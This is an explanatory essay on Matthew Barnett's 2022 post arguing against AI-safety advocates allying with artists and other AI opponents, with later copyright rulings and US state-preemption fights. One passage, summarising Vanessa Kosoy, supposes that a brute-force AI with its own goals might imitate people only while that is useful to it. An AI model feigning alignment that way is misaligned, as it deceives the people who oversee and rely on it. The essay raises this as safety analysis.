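# "Slightly Against Aligning With Neo-Luddites": Matthew Barnett's 2022 post and the question of whom AI-safety advocates should ally with

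## Who wrote the post, what prompted it and what does it argue?

"Slightly Against Aligning With Neo-Luddites" is a short essay on political strategy by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. He published it on 26 December 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about the dangers of AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Barnett was writing for AI-safety advocates, who campaign or work on policy chiefly because they fear catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. He asked whether they should ally with artists and workers who oppose AI for quite different reasons, and advised them not to work for those groups' policies unless very powerful AI was less than five years away.

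The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. By "neo-luddites" Barnett meant people who oppose AI mainly to protect jobs, art or ways of life. Many of them reject the word. c.trout, a commenter on the post who expected to fall into Barnett's category, complained that the word suggests "irrational and/or blanket technophobia" but was willing to reclaim it. "Aligning" in the title means forming a political alliance. In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and Barnett used the word in both senses.

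Matthew Barnett wrote the post. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, covered a related topic in his August 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?"

### The debate over slowing AI in 2022

In *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Alexander began by comparing AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil company employees and environmental activists went to the same parties and moved freely between each other's jobs. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies working to make AI more capable. Yet many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was delay. People with those beliefs might be expected to turn against the AI companies as environmentalists had turned against oil companies, by glaring at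 friends who took jobs there or agitating for regulation.

Alexander wrote that such a person might want regulation because they trusted governments to regulate wisely. Or they might expect governments to at least produce burdensome rules that hamstring the industry, much as the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. Someone with the second reason cares how burdensome the rules are but hardly cares what they require. Barnett argues against this second kind of reasoning in his post.

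Alexander also collected reasons against hostility. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, condensed them to three in her reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022, four days before Barnett's post. The first was that safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful developers would get to powerful AI first. The second was that avoiding such a race would require coordinating with the whole world, including large countries that are hard to talk to. The third was that people at AI companies were friends of the safety community, and their friendship helped ensure that the companies took safety seriously.

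Readers often thought Alexander endorsed these reasons. In a September 2022 note, reproduced on an archive page titled *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he said he had meant to give an overview of different opinions. In March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he wrote of slowing AI, "I'm not against it," and asked people to stop citing him as an authority against it.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, offers a further explanation for the friendship. Most safety researchers and most researchers at AI companies want a technological utopia and expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) to deliver it. They differ mainly over how hard alignment will be. Oil companies and most environmentalists share no comparable goal. If that is right, an AI-safety advocate in 2022 had more in common with an engineer at OpenAI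 than with an illustrator who wanted no AI images at all. An alliance with illustrators would therefore have gone against the advocate's own sympathies.

Grace thought the community had dismissed slowing AI too quickly. She used simple game theory to respond to the worry about arms races. In an ordinary arms race between two players, building weapons uses one unit, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. The result changes if any building also brings a 50 percent chance that both players lose all ten of their units. A player who builds alone then loses one unit on average, because the equal chances of gaining ten units and losing ten cancel out, leaving only the unit used to build. If neither builds, neither loses anything. If the other player is building, a player loses six units on average by joining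 in and ten by staying out. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint can hold. Grace said she had made up the numbers, and she concluded only that people shouldn't assume AI developers have to race each other.

On coordination, Grace pointed out that countries with very different cultures had held back human cloning without a world government, through shared caution and stigma. She denied that asking for caution betrays AI researchers, since most of them presumably do not want to destroy the world either. She also rejected the charge of luddism, writing that for someone who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, opposing it is about as luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She tentatively favoured slowing AI. Barnett, whom she thanks in her acknowledgments, wrote that he sympathised with many of her arguments.

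Barnett's post was prompted by a revolt among artists. Earlier that December, digital artists had protested en masse against AI art on ArtStation, a portfolio website for illustrators and designers. The Concept Art Association, a group for artists who design characters and settings for films and games, was raising money to hire a lobbyist to press for tighter intellectual-property law around AI-generated content. Barnett sympathised with artists who would lose income, but he thought the value of nearly free, personalised entertainment would be "truly massive". He expected most LessWrong readers to agree that protecting workers' incomes did not justify giving up a technologically richer world. c.trout disagreed that the value of such entertainment would be so great, and argued that a society should decide democratically which kinds of life, including an artist's, it makes available to its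 members.

Another commenter pressed Barnett on whether the artists deserved payment, and he agreed that in theory they did. Compensation would turn a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, in which the winners gain enough that they could repay the losers, into a Pareto improvement, in which nobody ends up worse off. But he saw no way to design payments that were both fair and hard to abuse.

Barnett, though, was arguing against a view he had heard from friends who shared none of the artists' aims. They thought AI-safety advocates should ally with neo-luddites anyway, because doing so would slow AI down.

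### The case against a policy alliance

Barnett had no great objection to advocates who say they agree with delaying AI, but for a different reason. He objected to a policy alliance, in which AI-safety advocates would work for another group's specific proposals in the hope that these are better than nothing and buy time for alignment research. He thought such an alliance might be mildly dishonest, but based his argument on its consequences.

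Stephen Casper, an AI-safety researcher who comments as scasper, replied under the post that Barnett was arguing against a straw man. Casper said Barnett had given reasons against adopting the neo-luddites' agenda or handing them power, but knew of nobody who proposed either. Casper distinguished both from allying with them for particular purposes. Another commenter, Lauro Langosco, said that in a successful alliance each side looks for interests it shares with the other and pushes for those. Langosco was not sure this would work but thought it worth trying.

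The complaint has some force, because Barnett named no one who held the view he was attacking. But in the same comment thread, a pseudonymous user, Dzoldzaya, wrote that safety advocates should endorse any proposal that is "better than nothing", provided they took into account the risk of ending up with worse rules in the long run. That is very close to the position Barnett described, and it makes the disagreement with Casper and Langosco seem smaller than it did at first. An alliance confined to shared aims would satisfy most of what Barnett asked for, but he worried that people in a hurry would not keep to those aims.

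Much of the rest of Barnett's argument depends on his view that AI development has several inputs, mainly compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), data, and progress in algorithms. A law that blocks one of them doesn't stop the others, and whether the result is good depends on which input the law blocks and how. Barnett conceded that if progress were a single quantity that people could only speed up or slow down, almost any delay might be welcome, since it would give people time to reflect, debate and experiment.

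One danger of blocking a single input is an overhang, unused potential that builds up during the restriction and can cause a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a law kept developers from using most training data for ten years while chips and algorithms went on improving. When the law lapsed, developers could combine the new data, chips and algorithms all at once, and safety researchers would have little time to study the result. The commenter Noosphere89 quoted the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who made the same point and added that public pressure tends to affect careful developers most, because rules aimed at "AGI companies" may cover the ones with safety teams and miss competitors who say they are only building powerful tools. Barnett mentioned the overhang but set it aside because it was not his main reason.

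Barnett's main reason was that neo-luddites' proposals are poorly targeted. He judged policies by differential technological development, the idea of speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones instead of slowing everything equally. He argued that limits on compute would lead to a different kind of AGI from limits on data, and that some kinds will be easier to align than others. Neo-luddites do not choose their proposals with existential risk in mind (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), so they would reduce it only by coincidence. Some proposals could even make alignment harder. Barnett gave the example of a copyright law that left companies with little but public-domain works to train on.

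Four days earlier, Grace had argued nearly the opposite under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". She wrote that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, and that obstructing a car or a country takes far less understanding than making it run well. She therefore tentatively expected that even badly aimed efforts would slow AI on net. Casper agreed in the comments on Barnett's post, arguing that almost any rule that makes risky research harder or less profitable will slow it.

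These positions do not strictly contradict each other. A clumsy law could slow AI as a whole and still hurt safety research more than dangerous research. Grace herself counted moving effort from riskier work to safer work as one way of slowing dangerous AI. She and Barnett differ in their guesses about whether the time gained from a clumsy law would outweigh the damage to safety work. Barnett offered little evidence on this. He wrote that restricting data arbitrarily was "abstractly" worrying even though nobody could yet know which data would turn out to be useful. His argument shows that slowing AI might backfire, but not that it usually would, and the effect presumably varies from one proposal to the next.

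Barnett saw lock-in, the difficulty of replacing rules once they are established, as a reason for caution even about proposals that look mildly helpful. If advocates help pass a poor law now and later find a much better one, the poor law may make the better one harder to pass, so waiting keeps more options open. His 2022 post cited no historical case of this.

Dzoldzaya thought it unrealistic to talk of choosing, because AI-safety advocates "almost definitely can't choose what type of regulations are adopted". With luck they might get a part in the negotiations, where everyone else's interests would differ at least slightly from theirs. Dzoldzaya saw alliances as a matter of finding what the participants have in common, and thought it foolish to expect anything close to the best rules at the first attempt. Dzoldzaya also doubted that safety advocates had chosen the right allies so far, since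 techno-optimists seemed more dangerous allies than bureaucrats or neo-luddites, and suggested that an artist who has lost a livelihood to AI might be quite easy to persuade that AI is an existential threat.

This is the most damaging of the general objections, because Barnett assumes that advocates who hold out will later get a law closer to what they want. If they never have that much influence, holding out gains them nothing. Even then, they need not support whatever bill is on offer, because a small group that cannot write the law can still choose which bills to spend its time and money on. Barnett was advising on that choice.

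Barnett wanted AI-safety advocates to ask openly for regulation instead, on the grounds that AI could kill everyone. "Human extinction is actually quite a natural thing to care about," he wrote, and he expected the danger to become more vivid to the public as AI improved. Grace had some evidence for this. She reported that she had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago, and that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. Her conversations are anecdotes, though, and people who agree that AI is frightening may not support a law to regulate it.

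David Manheim complained in the comments that none of this told anyone what to do. He wrote that policy depends on details, and that advice such as "don't ally with X on topic Y" has little to do with how people make policy decisions. He considered even "block progress in compute" too vague to act on. In his view, the post encouraged social condemnation of anyone who collaborated with the enemy but gave no criteria for when collaboration is good or bad.

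Barnett conceded that he had been vague, and said he would not endorse funding the artists' lobbyist. Beyond that, he was asking people to be careful and not to rush into something because it seemed better than nothing. He was "certainly not" asking them to refuse to work or associate with neo-luddites. He also changed the title back to "Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites" to reflect his mixed feelings. Manheim agreed that giving money to the Concept Art Association would not be effective. The practical advice left after this exchange is modest. It is to judge each proposal by its effect on catastrophic risk, and not to fund a campaign just because it is against AI.

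### The five-year exception

Barnett allowed that his advice would be wrong if very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, he wrote, there might not be much to do except join "vaguely friendly groups" and help them pass poorly designed regulations, which he considered desperate but sensible. This exception follows from his reasoning about lock-in, since a bad law can block a better one only if there is time for more than one attempt at regulation, and without that time the alternative may be no law.

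The five years after the post end in December 2027, and in November 2026 well-informed people still disagreed about whether such AI would arrive by then. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently shortened his forecast a great deal. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would yield AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at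 around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

If Kokotajlo is right to expect superintelligence in 2027, Barnett's exception already applied when he published, and the rest of his advice was wrong at the time. If Erdil is closer to right, the exception probably did not apply. Whether it applied also depends on what counts as "very powerful", which Barnett did not define. Patel notes that an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, which might qualify under a loose definition.

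Barnett's reason for the exception concerns how much time is left when an advocate has to choose, so the five years should start again with each decision. Patel's date of 2030 falls mostly outside the five years from December 2022, but well inside the five years from December 2026. An advocate who shares Patel's forecast could therefore think Barnett was right in 2022 and still have good grounds, by Barnett's own reasoning, for a policy alliance today. The exception would not apply to an advocate who shares Erdil's median, which is about fourteen years away.

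### Barnett's later views

In 2022 Barnett thought delaying AI was good, other things being equal, but worried about how people would do it. A year later he opposed long delays altogether. In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright, regulate it strictly enough to have the same effect, or extend a pause they had meant to be short. His example of an extended pause was Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident. The government intended it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

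In 2022 Barnett feared that AI-safety advocates would end up serving neo-luddites' aims by joining their campaign. In this essay he feared instead that neo-luddites would take over a campaign the advocates had started. He wrote that a pause "may be hijacked" by people who fear for their jobs or simply like the status quo. The essay also gives the historical cases that the argument about lock-in had lacked. One is American nuclear power, where regulators could keep tightening the rules without any obvious limit. Alexander had used the same industry to show that burdensome rules work. Both men were right about it, since rules that are good at stopping an industry can also be hard to loosen.

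Barnett believed that a long pause would need worldwide enforcement, perhaps by a global police state, because the price of training advanced AI would keep falling until almost anyone could afford it. He also thought a pause would delay cures and great wealth, and he had come to doubt that catastrophe was likely. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to him to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality, whereas earlier arguments for AI risk had relied on the claim that human values are too complex for people to specify in a form that a machine could safely optimise. He concluded that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, but he was unsure about a brief one and open to other kinds of regulation.

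In 2025 Barnett co-founded the San Francisco start-up Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who later debated Kokotajlo. The company builds simulated software projects for training and testing AI coding agents. Its long-term goal, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), is to automate high-value work of every kind across the economy. That goal is directly opposed to what neo-luddites want. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google had completed its hiring of Mechanize staff by 12 September 2026, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Barnett's stake in automation is a fair reason to read his recent views on AI policy with some care, but a weaker reason to discount the 2022 post, which he wrote more than two years before the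 company existed and addressed to people who wanted AI to slow down.

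## Would the artists' demands have made AI safer or more dangerous?

In Barnett's copyright example, the artists succeed and Congress lets companies train commercial models only on works that are in the public domain or have very permissive licences. Barnett thought that talking to such a model might feel like talking to "a person from over 95 years ago", since American copyright in older published works lasts 95 years. He also expected researchers to lose useful data. In 2022 an AI company could generally get the data it wanted for alignment work unless the data was private, but under the new law it might not.

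### Models that learn only from old text

Researchers have since built something close to the model Barnett imagined. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because the American public domain currently ends there. As Willison (2026) pointed out, the text used to train the basic version of the model is therefore entirely out of copyright.

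Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using the model to talking with an "educated gentleman of the high imperial era", who is fascinating and well-read but full of bad ideas. Talkie's developers warn that it reflects the values of its sources and can offend users.

To measure how much the old text hurt talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Bad transcription was part of the reason talkie did worse. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books reached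 only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation.

Programming was much harder for the old-text models. After seeing a few examples of Python code, they could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Talkie's best-known success was changing a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

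*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with other models, including the paper's own, which was trained on text up to 1913. On a set of easy school science questions, talkie scored 56 percent, the 1913 model 43 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, 77 percent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Other languages have much less text. The pre-1918 Polish collection in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, has 3.1 billion words.

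A law that confined companies to old text would therefore have slowed them a good deal. But talkie exaggerates the effect of Barnett's law, which would also have allowed recent works with permissive licences. Wikipedia, a great deal of open-source code and most US federal government documents are free to reuse, and a model trained on them would not sound like someone from 1930. Talkie is also more modern than a model trained only on old text would be. Some later text slipped into its training data, so it has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and its developers used Claude, Anthropic's modern AI model, to help teach it to hold a conversation.

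### Would alignment research suffer more than riskier research?

Quintin Pope, commenting on Barnett's post, argued that data restrictions might make AI less safe. Pope thought the best hopes for alignment all begin with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy human behaviour, and that this is the main way human values get into language models. With less human writing to copy, a model would imitate people less reliably and might miss the subtler parts of their values. Pope also thought it might be unfair to deny many people any influence on the values of the first transformative AI systems. Talkie illustrates this concern, since the people who could publish in English before 1931 were a small and unrepresentative part of humanity.

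Casper replied to Barnett that showing harm to alignment research was not enough, because what matters is how much harder a law makes alignment research compared with risky research. He asked for a concrete story in which Barnett's copyright law would hurt alignment researchers more than the people making AI more capable. As posted, his comment also says that alignment researchers are "definitely the ones that are differentially data-hungry", which would support Barnett's argument. But his request for a story makes sense only if he meant that they are not.

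Casper's test is the right one for anyone who judges policies by differential technological development, as Barnett did. Barnett described how alignment research could lose data but gave no reason to think that other research would lose less. Pope gave such a reason, but it holds only if imitation passes on values.

Jaime Sevilla, who comments as Jsevillamol, doubted that copyright would affect the data most useful for alignment. He expected that data to be things like scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, which are mostly not public. Langosco agreed that the clear first effect of strong data restrictions would be to slow AI capabilities, and that any effect on alignment was more speculative. Langosco wrote that a ban on collecting users' conversations might do harm, but that the artists were not lobbying for one.

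Talkie's later training gives some support to Sevilla's argument. The developers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers, and Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this training. So feedback can change a model's behaviour a lot even when the text it first learned from stays the same. However, following instructions is much narrower than sharing human values, and the grader was itself trained on modern text, so a strict enough law would have prevented it from being built too.

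Another commenter, Chris_Leong, suggested that copyright restrictions might slow responsible projects in the West while less responsible ones continued in places where safety advocates have little influence. This is a version of the arms-race worry that Grace had tried to answer, and it could apply even if a law affected alignment and other research equally.

### Kosoy's three thresholds

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that most restrictions on data and compute might well do more good than harm, though she also described a way they could backfire. She believed that current methods lack some key ingredients of AGI but could still produce it by brute force, much as evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. She expected that route to use enormous amounts of data and compute and to produce an AI with its own goals. Such an AI might imitate people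 only as long as that was useful to it, and Pope's hope for imitation would then fail.

People who understood the missing ingredients could build AGI directly and with fewer resources. Aligning it would probably take additional resources, both for safeguards and because careful designers might have to avoid efficient methods that nobody fully understands.

Kosoy gave no figures. With invented numbers, suppose that directly built AI with no attempt at alignment needs 10 units of resources, aligned AI needs 30 and brute-force AI needs 100. A legal cap on resources would then have these effects:

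| Cap | Brute-force AI (100) | Aligned AI (30) | Directly built, unaligned AI (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| 20 | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The cap of 60 is the best of the three, since it rules out the brute-force route but still lets a careful developer build something aligned. The cap of 20 is the worst, because the only advanced AI anyone can build under it is unaligned. The cap of 5 delays advanced AI, but if the government then raises it gradually, it will pass through the range between 10 and 30, where only unaligned AI is possible. Jumping from 5 to 60 would avoid that range, but it is the kind of sudden release that Barnett feared would follow an overhang.

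This argument assumes that brute-force AI needs more data or compute than aligned AI, which needs more than AI built directly without alignment. Kosoy was fairly confident that the direct route needs the least. She only guessed that brute force needs the most, and noted that the order might differ between data and compute. If brute-force AI needed 20 units instead of 100, no cap could stop it without stopping aligned AI too. She also gave reasons why alignment might need little extra data or compute, including that a good theory should improve safety and capability together. In that case, the dangerous range would be narrow. She called her conclusion uncertain.

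Her model explains why stricter rules are not always safer. It also makes Barnett's complaint about poor targeting more precise, since a copyright law written to protect illustrators would fall on the right side of these thresholds only by luck. But a law written by AI-safety advocates would also need some luck, because nobody knows where the thresholds are.

### What the artists were asking for

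c.trout objected that Barnett had the artists' demands wrong. Drawing on a video that had circulated widely among visual artists, c.trout said they were not asking for an absolute ban on training with copyrighted work. They wanted companies to ask for consent, to pay, or both, and they wanted the treatment that musicians already got from a more aggressive music industry. c.trout had heard no calls to stop companies from collecting the vast amount of ordinary text on the internet, and considered it "a serious stretch" to get from the artists' demands to a language model that sounds 95 years old.

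c.trout also asked whether Dance Diffusion, a music generator that had faced tighter data restrictions, was any less aligned than the image generator Stable Diffusion. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure that, as c.trout admitted, but the comparison puts some pressure on Barnett's claim that limits on data shape how safe a model turns out to be.

Sevilla thought Barnett's post needed to look at specific policies, and he went through four that he expected the artists' movement to support. He considered labels on AI-generated content slightly good for safety, and noted that people in AI safety had already argued for them. He was more agnostic about the other three, which included denying copyright to AI-generated images and pressing social media companies to promote AI content less. Both would make AI-generated images less profitable, but he found it odd to hold AI content to a different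 standard from human work.

The fourth demand, that companies use only data whose owners have opted in, is the closest to Barnett's scenario. Sevilla expected it to make training more annoying. But he believed that hardly anyone sold curated training data because copyright in it was so hard to enforce. Stronger enforcement could create a business in large, well-made datasets, which might help AI companies, the opposite of what a safety advocate would want. He thought there might be a good moral case for requiring opt-in regardless of its effect on safety.

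Casper named one more possible demand, a legal duty to make models "forget" particular content on request. He thought it would burden only the company deploying the model. He also did not expect Congress to overhaul copyright law the way Barnett described.

### What the courts have done

Casper's forecast has held up so far. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) found that, at the start of November 2026, American courts had still not settled whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Barnett's imagined law would have settled that question. The dispute is about fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

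In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted works was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026, ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported. The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), and the judge rejected objections that it was too small.

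Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same month as Alsup's ruling. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books "highly transformative". To win, the authors therefore needed strong proof that this use harmed the market for their books, and they had offered none. Other authors with stronger evidence might do better. The thirteen have since asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

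Authors suing Meta also say that the Bartz ruling changed how the company gets its books. Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026) reports their claim that an internal presentation labelled pirated collections "Unsafe" and cited the ruling as the reason for Project Vellum, a programme to buy and scan printed books. If they are right, the ruling led Meta to pay for books rather than stop using them.

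The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that in September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a victory for Thomson Reuters over the start-up Ross Intelligence. Ross had used material derived from the editorial notes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to develop its own legal search tool. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers quoted in Law360's follow-up, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending suits almost immediately.

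The largest of those suits combines more than a dozen cases against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In September, the US Justice Department urged Stein to find that training is fair use (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*). *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds among the plaintiffs' supporters. Authors Alliance, another writers' group, backs OpenAI.

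The plaintiffs' side is largely asking for what c.trout described. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rights holders, told Stein that "robust licensing markets" for training data already exist. Some publishers have been signing deals with AI companies while others sue, and Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of both in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. Sevilla thought this kind of market might also lead to better datasets.

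Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. The High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In Munich, a regional court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised. Getty's difficulty supports part of Chris_Leong's worry, since a national rule about training may not apply to a developer who trains abroad.

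American law has so far made companies pay for how they acquired books but has mostly let them train on copyrighted work without paying, with Ross as the main exception. The rulings and settlements do not show whether copyright claims have slowed AI or hampered alignment research. A large slowdown seems unlikely, given the advances that led Patel to shorten his forecast. Big companies can also afford such payments, since the Anthropic settlement cost about as much as Google was reportedly willing to pay for Barnett's start-up.

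Alignment researchers at universities and charities have much less money than the companies, so a price on data could hurt them more. That would be the kind of story Casper asked for in 2022. But few of these researchers need half a million books, and they can often study or adapt models that others have already trained.

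## What have alliances with other opponents of AI won and cost?

Artists and authors have fought most of the copyright disputes on their own. But in four other American disputes between 2024 and 2026, at least some AI-safety advocates were on the same side as actors, unions, child-safety groups, populists or opponents of data centers. Whether Barnett's warning applies depends largely on whose policy the allies were promoting, which varied by dispute.

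### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required companies developing the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut a model down. State senator Scott Wiener proposed it with the backing of AI-safety groups. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it in 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

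Barnett had worried about safety advocates working for artists' policies, but here artists supported the safety advocates' policy, a bill that contained nothing about copyright or actors' likenesses. That supports Langosco's hope that the two groups could find shared interests, and Dzoldzaya's guess that artists would be open to persuasion about AI's larger dangers. The advocates also asked openly for the regulation they wanted, which is close to what Barnett recommended.

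Newsom vetoed the bill despite the actors' endorsement, objecting that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy", points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing documents that contain very little information. The safety advocates gave up little for the actors' support, but there is no sign that it changed the result.

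### The state-law moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. The moratorium would originally have lasted ten years. It would have left in place general laws that also covered AI, but Bullock says it would have replaced AI-specific laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing it from the bill. The amendment came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians.

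In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls the alliance against the moratorium "almost impossibly broad". Its members ranged from Democratic Party insiders to people with the politics of the right-wing site Breitbart News, and included unions and child-safety groups. State lawmakers (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) also signed a letter against preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI safety, publicised the letter.

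Supporters of the moratorium kept pushing for it. James Erwin, in *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, argued that the Senate had undermined America's narrow lead over China and should restore the moratorium in its next budget bill. But Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill that December, as Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) notes. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and opponents threatened to challenge it in court, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

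The members of this alliance only had to agree that states should be free to regulate AI, not on how states should do it. Casper and Langosco had defended this kind of limited cooperation. Barnett's argument about lock-in also supports it, because a ten-year bar on state laws would have been hard to replace. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, which the moratorium would have blocked. Of the four cases, this is the clearest success for a broad alliance, although the 99 to 1 vote probably exaggerates the alliance's strength, because senators had little reason to support a provision that was about to fail.

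### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that made the choice harder. The Great American AI Act offered federal safety rules in return for preempting state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

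The draft also provided for independent audits and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

ARI had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the bill would turn the minimum that state laws now set into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but he too rejected preemption.

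Their allies had other reasons to object. According to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Those summaries help artists find out whether a company has used their work. Check My Ads published a letter urging the Senate to reject the draft. Its signatories included two large unions, AFSCME and the American Federation of Teachers, and the arts group Arts North Carolina.

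Leicht thought the 2025 alliance had made a deal nearly impossible. It was good at blocking proposals, but its members agreed on little else, and most would never accept preemption in return for rules about catastrophic risk. He complained that ARI's campaign, which included an advertisement ending with a candlelight vigil for dead children, hardly mentioned the draft's safety benefits.

Leicht thinks the greater harm was the effect on other politicians. A politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright, privacy or jobs might now expect attack ads for proposing a compromise. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway.

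If Leicht is right, safety advocates turned down rules they wanted partly to protect their allies' laws on other subjects, which is a version of Barnett's worry. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its partners gave their own reasons for opposing the draft. ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* warns that technology companies would use such a broad provision in court to challenge laws that its drafters never meant to override.

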